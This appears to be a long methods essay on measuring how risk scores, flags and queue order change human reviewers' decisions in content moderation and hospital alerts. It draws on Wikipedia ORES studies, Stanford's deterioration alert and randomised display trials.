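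Moving the most suspicious post down to rank 100 also leaves probable harm online for longer. A gentler method is to reserve a few places in the queue, say 5 in every 100, for posts drawn at random. Random posts at rank 10 are as harmful on average as random posts at rank 90, so if reviewers keep acting on them at different rates, the rank is the cause. However, data builds up slowly with this method, and if the platform draws from all its posts, only about 4 in 100 of those drawn will be harmful.

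Some methods avoid deliberately changing the order of items. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) criticises swap experiments as statistically inefficient and uses rank changes that have already happened. *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search* (2018) takes a similar approach on eBay, comparing products that appeared at different ranks for the same search. On eBay's past data, the model corrected for position bias outperformed one that ignored position.

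Review queues are less suited to this approach. A search result stays available after a click, but a post usually leaves the queue once a reviewer has dealt with it. The posts that appear at several ranks are therefore mostly ones that nobody acted on. A post may also move up because more users have reported it, and those reports are themselves evidence of harm.

If a platform always sorts by score, its data may not show whether removals are rare at rank 100 because reviewers seldom look there or because the posts are harmless. In simulations from *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025), a model that estimated each item's relevance separately could not recover position bias unless items changed rank. A model that predicted relevance from the items' features could recover the bias even from a fixed order, but only when its assumptions were right. When they were wrong, the error grew as the rankings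 became less random. A platform that relies on its model's features to separate harm from rank runs the same risk.

### When the correction fails

Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered the rankings on a major search engine and compared several explanations of the resulting clicks. The position-based model, in which attention simply declines from one rank to the next, fitted poorly. The best explanation for clicks at the top of the page was a "cascade" model, in which people read downwards and leave when they find a good result.

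Moderators have no reason to stop at the first harmful post, but how far they get down the queue still depends on the items above. Thirty long arguments take far longer to judge than thirty obvious adverts. An average examination rate for rank 100 would therefore be too high on days when the queue starts with long arguments and too low on days when it starts with obvious adverts.

Items at the same rank can also attract different amounts of attention. In *Beyond position bias*, Yue, Patel and Roehrig reported experiments on Google search in which results with more attractive titles drew extra clicks that their relevance did not explain. A lurid headline could similarly draw extra attention in a moderation queue, and the position-based model would count that attention as evidence of harm.

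The opposite mistake is to attribute too much to attention. Wang and Pregibon (2010), in *User browsing models*, studied search adverts whose click rates varied with the clicks on the adverts above them. They found that much of this variation came from real differences in relevance, though earlier work had attributed it all to attention. Similarly, reviewers may act on a run of posts in a moderation queue because one spammer wrote them all, not because the reviewers were paying closer attention. Wang and Pregibon also found that the model that best predicted clicks was not always the best at predicting relevance, so a model that fits a platform's removal log well doesn't necessarily measure harm correctly.

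Trust in the ranking causes a problem that division cannot fix. A reviewer who knows that the queue puts the worst posts first may judge a harmless post more harshly at rank 1 than at rank 100. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, use a model that allows for this:

P(action) = e × [a × h + b × (1 − h)]

Here e is the examination rate at a rank, and h is the share of posts that are harmful. Reviewers act on the harmful posts they examine at that rank at rate a, and on the harmless ones at rate b. The table assumes that 30% of posts are harmful and that reviewers wrongly act on harmless ones twice as often at rank 1.

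| | Rank 1 | Rank 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Examined (e) | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Action on harmful posts, if examined (a) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Action on harmless posts, if examined (b) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Observed action rate | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| After dividing by e | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| After subtracting and dividing | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Division alone makes the posts at rank 1 look more harmful than identical posts at rank 100. Low examination removes actions that should have happened, and division restores them. Trust adds actions that should not have happened, so the platform must subtract them first:

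h = (observed action rate − e × b) ÷ [e × (a − b)]

Vardasbi and colleagues proved that no method that only reweights actions can remove this bias in general. A constant error rate is less serious. Joachims and colleagues showed that if people wrongly click on irrelevant results equally often at every rank, enough corrected data will still identify the best ranking.

Subtracting requires a and b for each rank, and blind labels are the most direct way to get them. Neither correction can estimate harm among posts that nobody examines, because both would have to divide by zero.

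### How the mix changes reviewers' standards

In the worked example, 4% of all posts are harmful, but 30% of the posts that pass the filter are. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare and to raise more false alarms when targets are common, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

Some of this adjustment is reasonable. Suppose a phrase is ten times as common in harmful posts as in harmless ones. A post with that phrase has a 29% chance of being harmful in the unfiltered stream and an 81% chance in the filtered list, provided the classifier did not already use the phrase to select the post. A reviewer is then right to need less persuading on the filtered list.

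That argument is weaker when the reviewer can see everything the decision depends on. Whether a comment contains a banned slur doesn't depend on how many other comments contain one. A reviewer may also carry a standard from one list to another, for example by judging harmless posts in the unfiltered stream too harshly after working through the filtered list.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied the prevalence effect in people sorting pictures of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and other cells. They began with data from two laboratory experiments with 96 students, who knew the share of blast cells before each block of pictures. As the share rose, the students missed fewer blast cells and raised more false alarms. When 10% of the cells were blasts, the students missed 51% of the blasts.

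When 10% of the cells were blasts, a majority vote of seven students missed more of them than a single student did, because voting makes the more common answer even more common. If each of three moderators has a 40% chance of recognising a harmful post and they judge independently, a majority of them will recognise it only 35% of the time.

The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. Two thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20% of these showed blast cells in every group. For the other third, users saw the correct answer after responding, and their responses determined their place on the leaderboard. Blast cells appeared in 20% of these feedback images for two groups and in 50% for the other two. One group in each pair answered yes or no, and the other gave a probability with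 a slider.

On images without feedback, users who received the 50% feedback missed fewer blast cells and raised more false alarms than users who received the 20% feedback, even though the share of blasts in those images was the same. With the 20% feedback, individuals missed about 35–40% of blast cells and wrongly marked about 10–15% of other cells as blasts. When the researchers combined nine yes-or-no answers for each image, the group still missed 28% of blasts. An image classifier trained on those combined labels missed 24%, so most of the bias passed into the model.

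The slider answers allowed a correction. The researchers used the images with known answers to fit this formula, where p is the original probability and f is the corrected one:

ln[f ÷ (1 − f)] = α × ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] + β

Changing β moves all the probabilities up or down, while changing α spreads them out or pulls them together. In the group with 20% feedback, correcting each person's answers separately raised individual misses to about 60%. But when the researchers averaged nine of these corrected answers and then corrected the average, misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

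The experiment shows that the mix of feedback can shift people's standards, but a filter may not shift them by the same amount. Users with the 50% feedback saw more blast cells overall (30% instead of 20%), but they also had more practice at recognising them and a stronger incentive to answer "blast". A filter changes what reviewers see without necessarily telling them whether they were right. However, going from 4% to 30% is a much larger change in the mix than going from 20% to 30%. Epping and colleagues also caution that the effect may differ in content moderation.

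A shift in standards could also partly explain why reviewers in the worked example were harsher on harmless posts with a flag than on those without one. In a sorted queue, the mix of harmful and harmless posts also changes as reviewers work down it. On Monday, about half the posts at the top are harmful, compared with 14% at rank 900. A reviewer who sets a standard at the top may apply it too harshly further down, or may start to miss harmful posts as they become rarer.

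### Sorting instead of cutting

Huggle, a program that Wikipedia patrollers use against vandalism, sorts edits by how likely they are to be damaging. It combines the ORES score with other information in its own model, and its users are meant to review the most suspicious edits first. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that this design might match scrutiny to the likelihood of harm, but they did not measure its effect.

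For the Monday and Tuesday batches, the number of harmful posts that reviewers open depends on how the platform arranges the list:

| List | 900 posts opened | 500 posts opened |
|---|---|---|
| All posts, by time | 36 | 20 |
| Filtered posts, by time | 270 | 150 |
| Posts sorted by score | 288 | 200 |

Removing low-scoring posts produces most of the gain. Sorting the remaining posts by score adds more when reviewers are short of time, because a filtered list in time order gives a post scored 0.49 no priority over one scored 0.11.

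Sorting also removes the fixed jump at a threshold. Reviewers still stop at some score each day, but that score changes from day to day. If half of all days are like Monday and half like Tuesday, posts scored above 0.30 always get opened, posts between 0.14 and 0.30 get opened half the time, and posts below 0.14 never get opened. With more variation between days, the chance of a post being opened would rise gradually with its score instead of in steps.

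Under either design, reviewers who stop at rank 1,000 miss the 100 harmful posts that the classifier scored too low, which are scattered among 8,900 harmless ones. A sorted list lets reviewers continue past that rank on a quiet day, but a filtered list ends there.

Sorting by likelihood also ignores severity, so an almost certain advert for fake sunglasses will appear above a possible threat of violence. Some of the Reddit moderators who chose items out of order were correcting for this, so an auditor shouldn't treat every departure from the queue order as carelessness.

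Hospitals face a related choice when software moves scans with suspected urgent findings up a radiologist's worklist. Radiologists normally read every scan eventually, so the order affects how long patients wait, not whether their scans are read. Suppose 100 scans are waiting, each takes five minutes to read, and the software moves 10 of them from random places to the front. The average wait for those 10 falls from about 248 minutes to 23, while the average for the other 90 rises by 25 minutes. A patient with an urgent condition that the software missed would be among the 90. A hospital that times only the flagged scans will overlook that patient's longer wait.

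## Measuring a flag's effect from existing records

Unlike a sorted queue, a flag switches on at one fixed score, so an auditor can measure its effect from old records without running an experiment.

Comparing all flagged items with all unflagged ones doesn't measure the flag's effect. In the worked example of 10,000 posts, reviewers acted on 31% of flagged posts and 0.2% of unflagged ones, but the flagged posts were also 27 times as likely to be harmful. Comparing the months before and after a tool's launch is also unreliable, because other things change in that time. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried this for Wikipedia's flags, but could not isolate the flags' effect because reverts varied so much over time.

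Regression discontinuity avoids both problems by comparing only items whose scores fall just above or just below the threshold.

### How the method works

1. For each item, find the score it had when reviewers could first see it, and the threshold in force at that moment.
2. Keep only the items whose scores lie within a small distance of the threshold, called the window or bandwidth.
3. Fit one trend line to the items below the threshold and another to the items above it, showing how the share acted on changes with the score.
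4. Extend both lines to the threshold. The gap between them is the estimated effect of the flag.

Suppose a tool flags posts that score 0.50 or higher, and an auditor examines only posts that score between 0.47 and 0.53. Below the threshold, the share of posts that reviewers remove rises from 4% at 0.47 to 7% just before 0.50. Above it, the share rises from 15% at 0.50 to 18% at 0.53. If the posts are spread evenly across these scores, reviewers remove 5.5% of the lower group and 16.5% of the upper group, a difference of 11 percentage points. Three of those points would exist without the flag, because removals rise with the score. The flag's effect is the other 8 points, which is the jump from 7% to 15% at the threshold.

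Model error can't easily produce such a gap, because posts scored 0.499 and 0.501 have almost the same chance of being harmful. If the model is badly calibrated and only 10% of posts scored near 0.50 are harmful, then about 10% are harmful on each side of the threshold. This kind of error moves both lines up or down together, and only the display changes abruptly at 0.50. Model error does influence which posts score near the threshold, however, and a flag may affect harmless posts differently from harmful ones.

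This reasoning assumes that the chance of harm changes smoothly with the score, that only the display changes at the threshold, and that the people who write the items can't choose which side they land on. Spammers who could see the scores might reword their adverts until they scored 0.49, which would add unusually skilful spam to the lower group. TeBlunthuis and colleagues think this is unlikely to be widespread on Wikipedia, where editors have little control over their scores.

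The method also requires a clearly defined effect. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a typical regression discontinuity assumes that crossing the threshold determines the treatment, while many prediction tools only inform a person's decision. This makes the effect of "the model" hard to define. The effect of showing a flag is easier to define because the threshold fully determines which items get one.

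### Finding the old scores and thresholds

An auditor needs the scores and thresholds that were in use when each item was reviewed. Running today's model on last year's items doesn't recover those scores, because reviewers saw the scores of last year's model. Using the wrong threshold also distorts the result. Suppose the true jump at the threshold is 10 points and a team moved its threshold from 0.30 to 0.40 halfway through the year. An auditor who uses 0.30 for the whole year will measure a jump of about 5 points, because 0.30 was the threshold for only half the year.

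According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Make presence and targets of ORES filters configurable*, engineers could set a threshold in Wikipedia's configuration either as a fixed number, such as 0.123, or as a target, such as the highest recall available with at least 99% precision. With a target, the software looks up the matching score in the model's statistics, so the threshold can move when engineers retrain the model, even if nobody edits the configuration.

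Individual editions could also depart from the defaults. A configuration on Wikimedia Phabricator shows that Finnish Wikipedia used the standard settings for the "damaging" model but its own setting for one of the filters on editors' intentions. Engineers also adjusted the usual targets by eye, including for Serbian Wikipedia. According to Phabricator's *Formalize fallback rules for automatically determining ORES threshold levels*, if the threshold with 90% precision found fewer than about 8% of bad edits, the engineer used one with 80% or 75% precision instead.

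Thresholds chosen this way are hard to reconstruct, but they suit the method well because there is no reason for the edits themselves to change at those exact scores. TeBlunthuis and colleagues took each edit's original score from a Wikimedia Foundation log. To work out the threshold in force for every edit, they combined the configuration files, the trained models, the code and the server log, which records when each change went live.

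### The Wikipedia study

The study keeps only edits scored within 0.03 of a threshold. Across its 23 language editions, about 14.2 million edits scored that close to the "maybe damaging" threshold, 2.3 million to "likely damaging" and 395,000 to "very likely damaging". The researchers sampled up to 5,000 edits from each combination of edition, type of editor and revert outcome, then weighted the sample to restore the true proportions. They left out edits made by bots.

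The outcome is whether someone other than the editor reverted the edit within 48 hours. An edit counts as reverted if a later version of the page is identical to one from before the edit. A patroller's repair of a bad sentence does not count unless it restores the old page. The 48-hour limit excludes many false matches, such as when someone blanks a page and another person restores it, but leaves time for most patrolling.

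For each threshold, TeBlunthuis and colleagues fitted this equation:

ln[P ÷ (1 − P)] = α₁ × d + τ × F + α₂ × d × F + α_w

P is the chance that someone reverts the edit, d is the edit's score minus the threshold, and F is 1 if the edit has the flag and 0 if it doesn't. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a revert, which keeps the predicted chance between 0 and 100%. The terms on the right work as follows:

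- α₁ × d is the trend below the threshold, since reverts become more common as scores rise.
- τ × F is the jump, and τ is the number the study set out to estimate.
- α₂ × d × F allows the trend to be steeper or flatter above the threshold.
- α_w is a separate baseline for each edition, because some communities revert more than others.

At the threshold, d is zero, so both trend terms disappear. τ is then the only difference between a flagged edit and an unflagged one on the same edition.

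The flags increased reverts at all three thresholds. The table gives the study's 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model. The last two columns are calculated from the intervals' midpoints.

| Threshold | Reverted just below | Reverted just above | Increase | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging (yellow) | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% | 11.6 points | 3.5 |
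| Likely damaging (orange) | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% | 22.4 points | 2.7 |
| Very likely damaging (red) | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81% | 7.5 points | 1.5 |

The study's estimate of τ for the yellow flag is 1.23. Raising e to that power gives an odds ratio of 3.4, which agrees with the percentages. An edit with a 5.65% chance of being reverted has odds of 0.0565 ÷ 0.9435, or 0.060. Multiplying by 3.4 gives odds of 0.205, which correspond to a chance of 0.205 ÷ 1.205, or 17%.

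At the yellow threshold, the odds ratio is 3.4, but the chance of a revert rises only about threefold. The gap is wider at the red threshold, where the odds rise by half but the chance rises by only a tenth.

Which flag appears most powerful also depends on the scale. Yellow has the largest effect on the odds of a revert, but orange causes more extra reverts per 100 edits, about 22 compared with 12 for yellow. To estimate how many more users a flag will penalise, a team needs the effect in percentage points and the number of items near each threshold. On Wikipedia, about six times as many edits fell near the yellow threshold as near the orange one.

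The model applies one average jump to every edition, because only the baseline α_w differs between editions in the equation. The percentages for English Wikipedia are therefore not a separate measurement of that edition.

### What each jump includes

Each jump measures the effect of one display compared with the next one down. An edit just below the red threshold normally has an orange flag, so the top jump measures the effect of a red flag compared with an orange one. The middle jump compares orange with yellow for patrollers who have switched on yellow, and orange with a plain line for everyone else.

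Yellow's large effect is puzzling because RCFilters left that colour off by default. One possible explanation is that Wikimedia's code uses the same score ranges for filters and highlights. When a patroller selects the "may have problems" filter, edits just below its threshold disappear from the list, whether or not the patroller uses yellow. Patrollers who follow MediaWiki's advice to filter broadly and highlight narrowly would use this filter without the yellow highlight. Much of the jump could therefore come from hiding edits rather than colouring them.

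A second file of Wikimedia's code shows other uses of these thresholds. In the older interface, patrollers could see the letter "r" beside possibly damaging edits and could hide edits that fell below their chosen level. The regression measures the combined effect of everything that changes at the threshold. If the filter caused most of the jump, removing the yellow colour would change very little.

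Bots may account for some of the jump at the top threshold, "very likely". TeBlunthuis and colleagues know of bots on some editions that automatically revert edits above this threshold, and they are less confident in the result there. Excluding edits made by bots doesn't solve this, because these bots revert other people's edits. A platform that logs who took each action can limit the count to actions by human reviewers.

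Some patrollers saw plain lines instead of coloured flags, so the jump in actions at the threshold averages their behaviour with that of patrollers who saw the flags. A "fuzzy" regression discontinuity corrects for this by dividing the jump in actions by the jump in exposure. Suppose crossing a threshold raises the removal rate by 4 percentage points and, according to display logs, raises the share of posts shown with a flag from 0 to 50%. The effect of showing the flag is then about 8 percentage points, provided that the threshold affects removals only through the flag.

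*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023) used a fuzzy regression discontinuity design on 412 million Facebook comments to measure how automated moderation affected later rule-breaking. The results therefore don't show how reviewers respond to a flag.

Wikipedia's records cover reverts but not openings, so each jump combines the two factors. A platform that logs openings can run the regression twice, first with "opened" as the outcome and then with "acted on". A third regression on opened posts alone would not isolate the flag's effect on judgement. Reviewers who open an unflagged post often have another reason to, such as an alarming title, so the unflagged posts they open are probably worse than the flagged ones, which would hide some of the flag's influence.

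Another limit is that the jumps measure the flag's effect only on edits near a threshold. Patrollers might revert an edit scored well above the "likely" threshold even without a flag, because the damage is obvious. Multiplying the 22-point jump by the number of orange edits could therefore badly overstate how many reverts the flag caused. The jumps also don't measure the effect of introducing flags to a site that had none, because the flags may have drawn attention away from edits just below each threshold.

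The sample's timing is another limitation, because TeBlunthuis and colleagues used edits made just after each edition introduced the system, when patrollers may have paid unusual attention to it.

### A second analysis with much smaller jumps

Wang and Zhu (2022), in *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, applied almost the same equation to about 4 million edits from 2019 and 2020. They used the same tool and the same 0.03 window, on 17 of the editions that had all three levels. Their overall estimates of τ were 0.02 for "maybe", 0.03 for "likely" and 0.18 for "very likely". Even the "very likely" flag raised the revert rate by only about 3 percentage points.

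They then divided the editions by size. Small ones had fewer than 100,000 edits a month and large ones more than 500,000.

| Threshold | All 17 editions | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe | 0.02 | 1.26 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Likely | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Very likely | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The lowest flag had a strong effect in small communities and almost none elsewhere. Wang and Zhu suggest that patrollers on small editions look for anything possibly harmful, while those on large editions focus on quickly removing the worst damage. Even the 1.26 amounts to a rise of only about 2.4 points, because people revert very few edits near that threshold on small editions.

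These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. The 2021 model estimates a threefold rise in reverts on English Wikipedia, a large edition, at a threshold where Wang and Zhu find no rise on large editions. TeBlunthuis and colleagues wrote in a blog post that the later paper replicated much of their work and showed that differences between communities may matter. Such differences would explain why one average jump fits English Wikipedia badly, but not why the two overall averages differ so much.

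The sampling may be partly responsible. The limit of 5,000 edits per group gives small editions a much larger share of the sample than of the full data, and the weights must correct for this. The 2021 estimate of 1.23 is close to Wang and Zhu's 1.26 for small editions, as one would expect if the correction were incomplete, though this may be a coincidence.

Wang and Zhu's jumps could also be too small if they did not account for threshold changes during the period, since their formula gives each edition a single threshold per filter. They also describe RCFilters as on by default, but TeBlunthuis and colleagues say each user had to enable it, so it is unclear who saw the flags.

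TeBlunthuis and colleagues released their data and code, so another researcher could test these explanations. The size of the effect at the two lower thresholds remains unsettled. Both papers find a clear jump at the top threshold, but bots also operate there.

Wang and Zhu also compared articles by how many people had recently edited them. The "very likely" flag raised the revert rate by 4.1 percentage points on the least active articles and by 2.3 points on the others. Most of the difference comes from the baseline, so it is weak evidence that the flag matters more where fewer people are watching. People reverted about 65% of such edits on the least active articles and over 80% on the others, where fewer edits were left for a flag to affect. In log-odds, the effects were nearly equal, between 0.15 and 0.19.

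### Checks to run, with a hospital example

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024), a study of a hospital alert, shows how to test such a result. Software at Stanford Hospital scored patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes for their risk of suddenly getting worse. When a score reached 65, the software alerted the patient's nurse and doctor, who were supposed to meet and work through a checklist.

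The researchers studied 9,938 patients on four units and based their main estimate on the 963 whose highest score was within 7 points of the threshold. The alert lowered the chance of an emergency by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). An emergency meant a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care, or a cardiopulmonary arrest. With deaths in hospital included, the estimated reduction was 7.0 points and the interval included zero.

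The following checks apply equally to a moderation tool.

An auditor can check for **bunching** by counting the items in narrow bands of scores on each side of the threshold. An excess just below it suggests that people have learned to avoid the flag. Gallo and colleagues used the McCrary test, a standard test for such an excess, and found no sign of one. If a tool rounds its scores, many items will score exactly at the threshold, so the auditor must also find out whether those items get the flag.

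If the same regression shows a jump in a trait the flag can't change, such as the age of the account or the length of the post, the two groups differed from the start. The hospital study found no clear jump in patients' age or in an index of their other illnesses. The estimated jump in age was 1.5 years, with an interval from −2.4 to 5.3, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

**Placebo thresholds and periods.** The auditor can look for a jump where the display did not change, either at other scores or in the months before launch. Gallo and colleagues tested patients whose scores the software had calculated but not shown to staff. They found a change of 2.7 points in the opposite direction, with an interval that included zero. If a platform has moved its threshold, the auditor can also check whether the jump moved with it, which would be strong evidence that the display is the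 cause.

Repeating the analysis with narrower and wider windows shows how much the result depends on window width. A narrow window compares more similar items but gives noisier results, while a wide one relies more on the assumption that the trends are straight. In the hospital study, a standard procedure gave a window of 6.09 points, and the reduction with that window was 11.9 points. The researchers preferred 7 points because an outlier seemed to have influenced the procedure's result. With windows wider than 9 points, the confidence interval included zero, so the evidence for a benefit is fairly fragile.

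The right window width also depends on where the threshold lies. In early figures for English Wikipedia posted on Wikimedia Phabricator, raising the cutoff from 0.85 to 0.95 increased precision from 56% to 100%. Where quality changes that quickly, even a window of 0.03 on each side of the threshold can contain quite different edits, and an auditor who fits straight lines can mistake a sharp curve for a jump.

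**Other uses of the threshold.** The code, the bots and any connected tools need to be searched for other uses of the same cutoff, and for a second threshold inside the window. On Wikipedia, this search turns up the filters, the letter "r" and the automatic reverts. In the hospital, the alert always came with instructions to meet and use the checklist, so Gallo and colleagues attribute the benefit to all of these together.

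Passing all these checks is weak evidence of the model's accuracy. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six risk scores on 362,926 hospital visits. The score behind the Stanford alert did worse than NEWS, a simple score that staff can calculate by hand. An alert based on a relatively weak score may still help patients near its threshold if it prompts staff to look again.

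### When scores change after the flag

The Wikipedia study used one score per edit, calculated when the edit was made. A hospital patient gets a new score every 15 minutes, and Gallo and colleagues used each patient's highest score. They acknowledged that this could cause bias, because an alert may change the scores that follow it.

Suppose a patient's score reaches 66, staff respond to the alert, and the score never goes higher, though without treatment it would have climbed to 80. The analysis places this patient just above the threshold, beside milder cases that would have peaked at 66 anyway. A similar patient who scores 64 and then climbs to 80 falls outside the window, because the analysis uses each patient's highest score. The group just above the threshold therefore contains sicker patients than the group just below it, which makes the alert look less useful than it is.

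Gallo and colleagues expected any bias to run in this direction. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) shows mathematically that it can also run the other way, for example if closer monitoring after an alert raises patients' later scores. In one constructed case, treatment lowers the risk by 4 percentage points, but the analysis shows a 1-point increase. Later scores fall for half the patients and rise for the other half, so the number of patients on each side of the threshold stays equal and a bunching test finds nothing. Using more data or a narrower window around the threshold doesn't correct the error.

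Bunching is more informative if alerts push later scores in only one direction. In Hait's model, the bias in a yes-or-no outcome then can't exceed the relative gap between the numbers of patients just above and just below the threshold. If there were 100 patients just above it for every 90 just below, the bias would be at most 10 percentage points. A bias that large would almost equal the effect reported at Stanford, and a study with fewer than 1,000 patients near the threshold could easily miss the gap. Hait did not reanalyse the hospital's data, so the size of any bias there is unknown.

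The alternative is to use each patient's first score. This requires a fuzzy design, because some patients who start below the threshold cross it later. In Hait's model, this approach recovers the true effect as long as early and late alerts work equally well.

Platforms that rescore posts as user reports arrive have the same problem. If a flag leads a reviewer to limit a post's reach, fewer people see and report it, so its later scores are lower than they would have been. Auditors should use the score each post had when it first appeared to reviewers, and should distrust results based on its highest or latest score.

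## Measuring the effect by randomising the display

A team can use old records to measure the effects of only those displays that a platform has already used, and the records are most informative near a threshold. To find out what a new display would do, or how a flag affects items with very high scores, the team has to assign displays to items at random. Each display then gets a similar mix of harmful and harmless items, so if reviewers treat the items differently under different displays, the difference comes from either the display or chance.

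### What to randomise

| What varies at random | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Flag shown or withheld, item by item | What does a flag do to an item, whatever its score? |
| Threshold, within a narrow range | What does a flag do to borderline items? |
| Colour or number, by reviewer or shift | Does the form of the score matter? |
| Order within part of the queue | How much does an item's rank matter? |

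The way a tool withholds a flag affects what the experiment measures. If the tool silently drops an orange mark, the line looks like that of a low-scoring post, and the reviewer may infer that the post is safe. The experiment then compares an orange line with a plain one. If the tool prints "score hidden" instead, the reviewer learns nothing about the score, so the experiment compares knowing the score with not knowing it.

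Instead of a fixed threshold of 0.50, the tool could draw a separate threshold for each post between 0.45 and 0.55, and store it so that the flag doesn't change when the page reloads. A post scored 0.47 then has a 20% chance of a flag, and a post scored 0.53 has an 80% chance. The analyst compares flagged and unflagged posts with the same score. Unlike a regression discontinuity, this comparison needs no assumption about how harm rises with the score. Pooling all the posts in the range would be a mistake, because the flagged ones have higher scores on average.

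A test that compares colours with numeric scores should show each reviewer only one of the two during a shift. A reviewer who saw both on one screen would soon learn which scores orange stands for, and would then read the colours differently.

Shuffling only part of a queue, such as ranks 101 to 200, keeps the most suspicious posts at the top. Like reserving a few places for random posts, it shows how much rank matters, but only within the shuffled ranks.

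### Separating opening from judging

A trial has to log which items reviewers open, as well as what action they take, to separate the flag's effect on attention from its effect on judgement. Even then, the items opened with the flag shown aren't comparable to those opened with it hidden, because the flag changes which items reviewers open.

A third display solves this by showing the flag only after the reviewer has opened the item. In this hypothetical trial, each display gets 2,000 posts that scored above the threshold:

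| Display | Opened | Acted on | Share of opened posts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Flag only after opening | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| Flag in the list and after opening | 1,200 | 156 | 13% |

The top two rows have identical plain lines in the list, so reviewers open similar posts under both. The rise from 10% to 15% is therefore the flag's effect on judgement. Comparing the top and bottom rows would suggest a rise of only 3 points, because the flag in the list also led reviewers to open 800 more posts. These were less suspicious on average than the 400 they would have opened anyway, which lowered the action rate.

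The log should also record how long reviewers spend on each item. A reviewer who closes a long post after two seconds probably hasn't examined it. An analyst who counts it as examined will attribute too much of the flag's effect to attention and too little to judgement. The times also show whether reviewers spend less time on other posts because of the flagged ones.

For every item, the log should record the score, the display the tool assigned, the display the reviewer saw, the rank, the opening and decision times, the action, the reviewer and the shift. Items that nobody opened must stay in the data, because a fall in openings is one of the effects the trial is meant to detect.

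### When one item's flag affects another

A simple comparison of items assumes that a flag on one item doesn't change what happens to another. Because reviewers have limited time, it often does, an effect statisticians call interference.

Suppose the reviewers on a shift have 100 equally suspicious posts and time to open 40. They prefer flagged posts when they have a choice.

| Shift | Flagged posts opened | Unflagged posts opened |
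|---|---|---|
| No posts flagged | – | 40 of 100 |
| Half flagged at random | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| All posts flagged | 40 of 100 | – |

A trial that flags half the posts finds that reviewers open 60% of flagged posts and 20% of unflagged ones, an apparent effect of 40 percentage points. But flagging every post doesn't change how many posts reviewers open, because they open 40% of them whether all or none are flagged. The trial double-counts each opening that moves from an unflagged post to a flagged one, as a gain for flagged posts and a loss for unflagged ones. Randomising whole shifts to have flags on every post or on none gives the correct effect of zero.

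The error is smaller when the loss is spread over many plain posts. In the worked example of 10,000 posts, reviewers open 90% of the 1,000 flagged posts. Without any flags, the same 1,350 openings spread at random would cover 13.5% of all posts, so the flags raise a flagged post's chance of being opened by 76.5 points. If the platform withholds half the flags, reviewers open 450 of the 500 posts that keep theirs and spread the other 900 openings over 9,500 plain posts, opening about 9.5% of them. The measured effect is then 80.5 points, which is only 4 points too high.

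That trial would still not measure how much the flags reduce review of posts below the threshold. Of the 100 harmful posts there, reviewers open about 13 or 14 without flags but only 5 with them. Comparing whole shifts measures both this loss and the gain among flagged posts.

If one reviewer sees flags and a colleague on the same queue doesn't, the reviewer with flags will quickly take the worst posts and leave fewer for the colleague. The colleague will then seem to catch less harm, even if flags don't affect how well anyone judges. A platform should therefore show the same display to everyone working from the same queue at the same time.

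The general result also holds in online marketplaces, where *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (2020) finds that simple comparisons in experiments are biased when the people or listings in them affect one another, and unbiased otherwise.

### How reviewers adapt during a trial

Even with unlimited time, a reviewer who sees flags on half the items may treat those flags differently from one who sees flags on all of them. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) modelled judges whose willingness to follow a tool depends on what they have already seen from it. They compared two ways of dividing the same number of scores between two judges. Either both judges see scores on half their cases, or one judge always sees scores and the other never does.

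In one of their models, people take a tool more seriously the more often they see it. Suppose always following the tool would raise the removal rate by 10 percentage points, and reviewers follow it in 80% of disagreements if it covers every post but in 50% if it covers only half. Launching it everywhere would raise the removal rate by 8 points. In a trial that randomised individual posts and showed the tool on half of them, the measured increase would be 5 points.

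In another model, people tire of warnings and respond less as they see more of them. If reviewers follow the tool 30% of the time when it covers every item and 40% when it covers half, a full launch has an effect of 3 points, but the trial measures an effect of 4 points. Randomising individual items can therefore understate or overstate the effect of a full launch, depending on how reviewers adapt.

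Raji and Liu then simulated several judges using data from a real pretrial experiment in Wisconsin. Changing how they distributed the scores changed the estimated effect up to tenfold for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The simulated judges followed rules that Raji and Liu had written, so the tenfold figure suggests how large the error could get but doesn't measure the error in real courts.

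Few trials deal with this. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed how people's behaviour changes over time. They separate four effects, which a hypothetical platform could measure by comparing groups of reviewers in the same week:

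| Reviewers' experience | Harmful posts caught |
|---|---|
| Never had flags | 60% |
| Flags for the first time this week | 75% |
| Flags every week, including this one | 70% |
| Flags every week until this one | 55% |

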